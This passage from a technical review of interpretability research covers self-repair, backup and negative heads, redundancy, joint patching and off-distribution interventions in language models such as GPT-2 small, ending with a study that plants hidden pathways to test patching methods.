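McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. The head's function is much more general than its role in that circuit, and on ordinary text it mostly suppresses repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

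This kind of suppression produces self-repair automatically. The Name Mover Heads predict the right name, so the negative heads lower its logit. If a researcher ablates the Name Mover Heads, the negative heads have much less to suppress and stop lowering it. McDougall and colleagues measured how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

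The backup heads respond to the same ablation in a different way.

| Type of head | While the Name Mover Heads copy a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to that name | Lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends less to that name | Raises its logit | Attends more, so raises it more |

It is unclear which signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested an obvious candidate, the direction that the Name Mover Heads write to raise the right name's logit. They removed it from the backup heads' input, and most of those heads behaved much the same.

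Self-repair also affects the negative heads. When the researchers ablated head 10.7, the predictions it would have suppressed reached head 11.10, the other negative head, which often suppressed them instead. An ablation can therefore understate the importance of components that suppress an answer as well as those that promote it.

### Measuring self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on general text. Their measure compares the actual change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

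self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. After resample ablation with unrelated text, its direct effect is close to zero, so the logit is expected to change by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The measure does not distinguish backup from erasure. In an example based on one of theirs, a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 of the head's contribution is counted as self-repair. But nothing has been repaired in the ordinary sense, because the head and the neuron's response together added 0.3 and the output lost all of it. The score would be the same if there were no such neuron and a backup head started to contribute 0.7 after the ablation.

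Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads one at a time in models from several families, including Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Self-repair of the same head could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects with no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

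They are less worried about how this affects finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so those should still stand out even if their measured effects shrink considerably. Borderline components are more of a problem, because differences in self-repair could determine which ones a researcher includes.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Some self-repair occurs even when no later component changes what it writes. The model divides the final residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length, before it computes the logits. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls to S′ and everything that remains is amplified. For a head whose output feeds only into this final step, the change is:

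Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 10, and ablating it makes the scale ratio S/S′ equal to 1.02, then rescaling the original logit adds 0.2 and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the head's effect.

Ablations tend to shorten the stream because a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially on tokens where many components support the same prediction, while the replacement usually doesn't. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The amount of self-repair therefore depends on the replacement value, even if the rest of the network responds identically. For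 a last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Looking only at the total effect, a researcher might have concluded that the head worked against the correct answer.

On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Small direct effects gave extreme percentages, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100%. In places they also describe the result as up to 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if the direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

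Much of the rest came from neurons that oppose the ablated head. The neurons that contributed most to the self-repair typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The neurons involved vary with the prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested. These figures may exaggerate the role of a few neurons, because the researchers picked the strongest ones after the ablation, and many others changed slightly in directions that partly cancelled out.

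Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many components reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. A head that can copy a name would then do so only if no earlier head had copied it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text. Also, when they added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied by 1, 3 or 5, to the stream that head reads from, its direct effect fell in proportion to the multiplier. But no self-repair seems to occur when heads that continue repeated sequences are ablated, so the hypothesis cannot apply to every component.

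### Opposition that exists before the ablation

A single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that was responding to the ablated component all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this with the neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict, by moving them through a range of doses. (A dose of +1 is the original activation, 0 the midpoint and −1 the activation on the opposite statement.) The paper proposes that the contribution of a later unit is a straight line:

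E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is how much the unit adds to the model's margin for the right answer, "own" is its contribution when the verdict neurons are at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to those neurons. The paper calls a unit with a positive γ a relay, and one with a negative γ a counterweight because it pushes against the verdict neurons.

For a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the equation gives:

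| Dose | Contribution | Change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +2 |
| −1 | +2.5 | +4 |

The opposing unit follows the same rule in every row. Its coefficient is fixed, and the amount of "repair" is 2 or 4 depending on the intervention magnitude. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might think that the unit had changed its behavior to compensate for the damage.

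This could also explain some of the noise in earlier results. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, so the same unit would show almost no repair on some draws and about 4 on others, averaging 2. A fixed replacement has opposite doses on the two members of a pair, so its repair also averages 2 if the researcher tests both.

To measure E, the researchers set the verdict neurons to the chosen dose. They then replaced the later unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the verdict neurons were set to the same dose. E is the unit's total effect, or how much this replacement lowers the margin for the right answer.

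The researchers tested 81 units, mostly single neurons, in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They used the models' weights to find units that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". For 68 of the 81, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict new measurements at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

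One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowered the margin by 1.42 logits on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. At a dose of −1, it raised the margin by 0.47 and 0.61, which made up for 17% and 25% of what the intervention had removed. The featured neuron in Llama had a much smaller effect, and the one in Qwen still lowered the margin at −1. A negative γ therefore indicates which way a unit's contribution will change, but the unit may still do little to preserve the answer.

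Some evidence suggests that γ reflects the trained network and is not created by the experiment. The absolute value of γ tended to be larger for units whose input weights more closely matched the direction that the verdict neurons write (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, this match predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to γ. The models responded similarly before instruction tuning.

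The researchers also applied the method to the IOI circuit by moving Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards their activations on a prompt with the names exchanged. This can affect the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of them responded linearly, all with a negative γ, and five of those seven were backup heads. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the coefficient largest in magnitude, at −0.886, and the next largest was −0.127. A negative γ means that a backup head contributes less while the Name Mover Heads are working, which fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads attend less to a name that has already been copied. It does not mean that the head opposes the right name in the intact model.

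Two of the other three heads had no measurable response. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers moved head 10.7 along with the Name Mover Heads. An interaction between heads 10.7 and 11.10 plausibly explains the curve, since these two negative heads are known to interact, but the researchers added this step only after finding the exception.

### How much of self-repair this explains

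The data support a gradual response more strongly than a linear one. The doses of +½ and −½ lie between those used for fitting, so almost any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve predicted them with about one-sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of the data. Adding the quadratic term hardly changed γ, so the line is still a useful approximation.

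Each point also averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. As with steering curves, a steady average could hide abrupt changes in individual pairs, so separate curves for each pair would be more informative.

Outside the range from +1 to −1, the line's predictions are inaccurate. For the featured neuron in Qwen, it predicts a contribution of about 1.7 logits at a dose of −3 and 6.3 at −7, but the measured values were about 3.1 and 4.4. This limits the line's usefulness for standard ablations, which often land outside that range. Mean ablation did so on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

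*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the change in a unit's effect to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda report around 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one neuron's contribution, based on three selected neurons, whereas the 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect. The interventions also differ. Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but moving a neuron to its value on the opposite statement need not, because it replaces one signal with another of similar size. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its 4.5% limit does not apply to deletion, and recommends holding the normalisation factor fixed in that case.

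Normalisation also makes it hard to accept the paper's broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair for heads with no attention or MLP layer after them, which counterweights cannot explain. The paper's own evidence comes from one true-or-false task, read at a single answer position, and from one circuit in GPT-2 small. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not be typical, because the researchers chose units that write recognisable words about truth.

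Two other recent results, as the paper summarises them, suggest that parts of intact models often oppose one another. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that layers reduce the effect of the layers just before them. Oskin (2026) reported that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically several times as large as those supporting it. Both results are consistent with counterweights, but neither shows how much of self-repair is due to them.

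The account would fail for a true backup, a component that barely responds to small doses and becomes active only once the signal is gone. According to the paper, its results don't rule this out in other settings. A researcher who suspects a true backup can look for one by measuring the later components at several doses close to +1. A counterweight should begin to change immediately, while a true backup should stay nearly flat at first.

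## Redundant components and joint interventions

An ablation may also change little because of redundancy, where another component was already carrying the same information. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their outputs once the signal is gone. To tell the two apart, a researcher can ablate one component while holding the suspected substitute at its output from the intact run. If the behaviour survives, the substitute was already supplying enough of the signal. If the behaviour fails, it had survived the original ablation because the substitute changed its output.

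Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two kinds of redundancy with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had she not thrown. This is preemption, and Mueller puts backup heads in this category. In both cases, the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw, so a test that removed only her throw would suggest that it didn't matter.

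Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher who knows one cause can remove it and look for whatever takes over. When two causes overdetermine an outcome, removing either one alone doesn't change it, so it is unclear where to start. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up, so each component's effect can be measured.

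### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how redundancy affects a patching experiment. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately. In the table, the output is 1 when both inputs are normal and 0 when both are corrupted, and each ADDER input contributes one half.

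| Gate | Corrupt A or B alone | Corrupt both | Restore A or B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Corrupting one input at a time misses an OR gate, whose effect disappears only when both inputs are corrupted, and restoring one input at a time misses an AND gate, which needs both inputs restored.

Most automated methods for finding circuits corrupt connections and keep those that matter, so they handle OR gates badly. An algorithm that removes connections one at a time will discard the first input it tests, because the second still works, and then keep the second because it has become essential. The resulting circuit still reproduces the behaviour, so the missing branch doesn't show up in a faithfulness score. A different search order gives a different circuit.

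Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search. They label a connection AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits hurt performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With one search method and IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of combined circuits differed by about 90 fewer connections than pairs of corrupting-only circuits. As expected, the combined circuits were no more faithful.

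In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent spare copies. The labels are less reliable for individual connections. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND or OR, and the researchers avoid this only by assuming that both searches should keep the same number. They also report that removing a single OR connection changes the output little, but this is partly true by definition, because a connection is labeled OR only if the corrupting search missed it.

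### Redundancy and the size of the intervention

Gates treat an input as present or absent, but the result of an intervention also depends on how far it moves the input. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to a signal, and a behaviour requires the signal to total at least 0.5. The table compares this case with a model that has only one such component.

| Intervention | Two carriers: total | Two carriers: behaviour | One carrier: total | One carrier: behaviour |
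|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Present | 1 | Present |
| Set one carrier to 0 | 1 | Present | 0 | Absent |
| Set one carrier to −1 | 0 | Absent | −1 | Absent |
| Set both carriers to 0 | 0 | Absent | – | – |

When two components redundantly support a behaviour, zeroing one leaves the behaviour intact, while setting that component to −1 abolishes it. The −1 intervention shows that the component can influence the behaviour, but not whether a second component also supports it, because the result is the same either way.

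Measuring a full dose-response curve doesn't solve this problem. With two carriers, the behaviour stops when the altered one falls below −0.5. A single carrier would give the same curve if the behaviour stopped only when the total fell below −0.5. Only an experiment that changes both carriers can distinguish the two cases.

More carriers require a larger intervention. With n carriers, the altered one has to fall below 1.5 − n, which is −3.5 for five carriers. A null result at −1 would therefore not show that the component is irrelevant. If the later computation uses the larger of two signals instead of their sum, lowering one carrier has no effect at any magnitude, because the other still supplies a 1.

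Restoring a carrier to its natural value identifies it as a cause without extreme values, but requires a prompt on which the behaviour is absent. When both carriers are at 0, returning either one to 1 brings the total above 0.5 and the behaviour reappears. Mueller recommends a broader version of this idea, ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. The component counts as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour.

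*Many Are My Names*, an August 2026 study of the features behind a chatbot's default persona and the characters it plays, cites redundancy as a reason to prefer steering to ablation. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model can also read the same information at several tokens, and so recover at one position what ablation removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers associated with it. Steering adds to the signal, so its effect isn't hidden by other features or tokens that carry the same information. The researchers steered each feature in both directions, at twice its peak activation.

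The paper notes that steering at this fixed magnitude takes the model off its natural distribution, and its control suggests that this problem is substantial. Random directions of comparable size passed the test for a consistent effect 72%, 60% and 40% of the time at the three layers studied. However, none of them made characters behave like the default assistant, whereas several of the real features did, so the kind of effect is better evidence than the presence of an effect.

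The argument is a good reason to distrust a null result from ablating one feature, but a weaker reason to replace ablation with steering, because the model may not normally rely on a feature that produces a behaviour when amplified. Ablating the whole family of features would test more directly whether the model relies on them, but the researcher first has to know which features belong to the family.

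### Ablating groups of components

Group ablations often do much more damage than single ones. On a sorting task, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ablated a set of components that a gradient-based method had ranked as important. Ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8%, about 14 times as much. The paper describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but the sum of the individual losses is a fairer prediction than their average. For a group of ten, that sum would be 31%, and the joint loss would be about 1.4 times as large.

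Redundancy can also look more complete than it is if the readout records only the final answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how vision-language models answer when prior knowledge conflicts with the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated a group of heads did not change when they ablated any single head alone. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where a single head accounted for most of the group's effect. Ablating a single head still reduced the lead of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. These heads look more like inputs to an ADDER gate followed by a threshold than inputs to a strict OR gate.

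Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure such relationships with a cross-interaction term:

cross-interaction = (drop from ablating A and B) − (drop from ablating A) − (drop from ablating B)

For the gates in the earlier table, this gives +1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. A positive value means each component matters more once the other is gone. For larger groups, the total effect also includes terms for every set of three or more components, so effects measured one at a time may not predict what a whole circuit does.

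In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Removing more of a network can therefore do less damage, so the size of a drop is a poor measure of how much of the relevant mechanism an experiment has removed.

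The same method shows that the heads Wang and colleagues had grouped together as backups behave differently. Three of them, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads were ablated, which suggests that they contribute in parallel. Head 10.2 behaved more like a backup, since the ablation increased its effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the ablation.

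Interactions also depend on intervention magnitude. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved individual heads gradually from their clean activations to their corrupted ones, and the interaction between each head and the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for Name Mover Head 9.9 and positive for S-Inhibition Head 8.6. Moving a head only part of the way will therefore tend to produce a smaller interaction, even if the head has the same role.

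*Every Ablation Is a Dose* found a related pattern in models with two neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict. Moving both neurons affected later components more than moving either one alone. For small interventions, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, whereas the two would be equal if the neurons acted independently. The paper attributes the excess to redundancy, since when researchers move only one neuron, the other still carries the signal.

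### Searching for backups

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. It ablates each remaining head once with the known set intact and once with that set removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. The comparison is necessary because a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical when ablated in the intact model.

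Starting from the three Name Mover Heads, the method ranked the eight documented backups highly, scoring 0.941 on a scale where random ranking gives 0.5. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring the heads' effects only after removing the Name Movers scored 0.758, because this also picks up heads that already mattered before the removal. The researchers then tried other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. These groups averaged 0.40, so a disturbance of the right size was not enough to identify the backups.

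The paper also ran a version of the test to separate redundancy from self-repair. Removing the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the eight backups at their intact outputs lowered it by a further 0.57, so part of the remaining performance depended on the backups changing their outputs. About two-thirds of the original logit difference was left, and it must come from other components that changed their outputs in response to the removal or from ones that were already contributing enough.

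These results do not fully match those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that three of the eight backups barely changed in importance. This may be because *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures changes to the model's whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the logit difference between the two names. The evidence for the method is weaker beyond the documented backups. Its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123. The method also needs a known component to start from, so it is less helpful for finding strict OR gates in which every input looks unimportant.

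### Joint patching and the four-point test

Kadu and colleagues ask in general terms what patching one component at a time can establish. Suppose A feeds into B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Patching A makes B recompute, so b follows a along a line, b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its original value a₀. The experiment therefore visits only two lines in the space of possible combinations of a and b. The following term is zero everywhere on both lines:

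(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Adding any multiple of this term to a proposed formula for the output leaves every single-patch prediction unchanged but changes the predictions for patching both components. Two explanations can therefore fit all the single-patch data and still predict different results for a joint intervention.

The number of such explanations grows quickly with the number of components. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, but patching one component at a time supplies only 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30.0% of the space of formulas undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, so 71.4% is undetermined. These percentages describe the candidate formulas that an experiment can't rule out, not the probability that a published circuit is wrong. They hold exactly only when the connections are straight lines. For an idealised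 connection through a normalisation step, the hidden terms start at the fifth degree, and for one through a softmax there are none.

In real models, patching one component at a time gave weak evidence about interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Patching one component at a time could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas they considered, but in 171 runs, joint patching was more than ten times as sensitive to the interaction term predicted from the connection. Sensitivity here means the term's average squared size, so a tenfold difference means the term is about three times as large. The comparison measures how detectable such an interaction would be, but not whether the model has one.

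Comparisons between single and joint patching can be distorted when the two methods use different intervention ranges. In one version, the single patches extended half a step beyond the original and donor activations, while the joint patches used only donor activations. Joint patching then seemed to provide weaker evidence than single patching about at least one formula in 105 of the 185 runs. When both methods had the same range, the number fell to 9.

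To test directly for an interaction, Kadu and colleagues propose a four-point test. Let Y(u, v) be the readout when A has output u and B has output v, with 0 standing for a component's original output. The test computes

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T is zero if changing B has the same effect before and after the change to A. For the OR gate, T is −1, because corrupting B does nothing while A works but removes the whole effect once A is corrupted. Ordinary single patches don't give Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), since B recomputes when the researcher patches A, so the test needs two extra runs for each combination of values.

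The result was reassuring for one well-known connection in the IOI circuit, from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition Head altered a Name Mover Head's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across many combinations of values. The largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%. Deviations were also small on 24 new prompts, for which the researchers had set the criteria in advance. They still treat the result as exploratory because most of the values for the control heads were too small to separate from numerical noise.

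The four-point test holds the Name Mover Head's output at a chosen value, so it measures only how the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs. It excludes the main way S-Inhibition Heads are thought to work, which is by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend and therefore what they write. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute and found much larger interactions elsewhere in the circuit. Ablating S-Inhibition Head 8.6 halved the effects of both Negative Name Mover Heads, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. Two heads' outputs can therefore combine almost additively even in a circuit whose heads strongly affect one another.

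## Activations the network never produces on its own

An intervention on a component can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Later components may then respond in ways they never do on ordinary text, and the model may still give the answer the researcher predicted. This shows that the component can influence the answer, but the model may have reached it through computations it doesn't normally use.

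### Natural values in unnatural combinations

An intervention can produce an off-distribution activation by using extreme values, but also by combining values copied from real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for experiments that patch only some coordinates of an activation. For example, suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies √2, or about 1.41, from the centre.

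Each coordinate still has a natural value, but the combination is new. In any number of dimensions, patching coordinates is sure to stay within the natural set only if every combination of natural coordinate values is natural. Neurons that tend to rise and fall together don't meet this condition. The proof shows that some pairs of inputs will produce an unnatural combination, but not how many.

Replacing the whole vector at one token position avoids the problem within that vector, but the new vector may still be inconsistent with the activations at other positions, which come from the original prompt.

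To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three common methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds a difference-of-means vector, as in steering.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one or more directions that carry a chosen variable, then swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them.

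Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that one set of points has to travel to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The researchers do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because activations can differ from natural ones without causing harm.

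### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An activation that differs from those the network produces on its own is harmless to most claims if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, since W(h + v) = Wh. Later layers may also respond only to the sign of a value, in which case an unusual magnitude makes no difference as long as the sign is right.

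Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to control the model, but it misleads one who wants to know how the model normally works.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise class B. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages to each B activation, which should turn it into an A.

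| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed. The first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The second puts the hidden units in exactly the state that the first natural A produces. Yet each patched activation is 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so we can't tell from this distance which intervention used unit 3.

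A hidden pathway can also change behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can push the output towards a third class, C. With the first patched activation, the output switches from A to C when the signal passes 0.75, whereas a natural activation does not give C until the signal passes 1. If no test prompt has a signal between 0.75 and 1, the intervention looks safe.

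### The dispute over dormant pathways

An earlier and much-debated example comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They study patching along a single direction v of length 1, which changes an activation h to

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the activation on the other prompt. Everything at right angles to v keeps its original value.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero. Patching the third value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching instead along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third value, changes the hidden values from (1,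 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in the first value between the two runs makes the second value nonzero when patched along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that the next step in the computation ignores. For the MLP, that step is its output matrix, and for the residual stream they used the Name Mover Heads.

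| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway and call this an interpretability illusion.

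They expect such directions to be common, because the output matrix of this MLP maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions to zero, so activations can vary in many ways without changing the MLP's output. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, they found the same pattern for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, can change a fact by altering a layer that does not seem to store it.

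Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part. As evidence, they apply the removal test to the third value in the toy network, which both sides agree actually carries the signal. The patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

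This result depends on the size of the intervention. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector v, and a shorter v produces a smaller change in the patching formula. Rescaling v to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but under the formula it makes the loss smaller. Even after rescaling, the test cannot separate the two directions in the toy network, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The network has only one output, so both directions have the same connected part. The MLP in GPT-2 has many outputs, so the test can separate directions there. Wu and colleagues also note that the original code does rescale, so a shorter vector does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

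Their objections to the evidence are stronger. They argue that an intervention that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything relevant. A large percentage reduction in logit difference can also correspond to a very small change in probability. If the probability of the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the logit difference falls by about 50%. For the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not generalise. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that circuits often have several components that contribute to the same signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer.

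Despite their different language, both groups conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, their best direction switched 70% of answers in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. The MLP might still contain two signals that normally cancel, which a patch along one direction would separate. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. Either way, the MLP as a whole does not normally pass name position on to the output, so the patching result supports the claim that the direction can influence the answer, but not a claim about the model's usual mechanism.

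### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting such cases are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building such pathways into four models themselves: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with a detector that measures the input to a later MLP along some direction. The detector fires only above a threshold set slightly higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt, so the model's ordinary answers stay the same. Half of the detectors respond to overshoot along directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and the other half respond to movement along directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

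| Pathway type | What happens when the detector fires |
|---|---|
| Silent | A new, normally inactive unit writes to the output |
| Hijack | One existing neuron receives extra input |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons share the extra input |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons share it, but each stays within its natural range |

The first three types can be seen in individual units, which take values they never have on natural prompts. With an in-range pathway, each unit's value is natural and only the combination is not, as in the disc example.

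In the two main tasks, the model either chooses a verb that agrees with its subject or continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean differences multiplied by up to 5, and several versions of DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. Interventions that had succeeded but now failed had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

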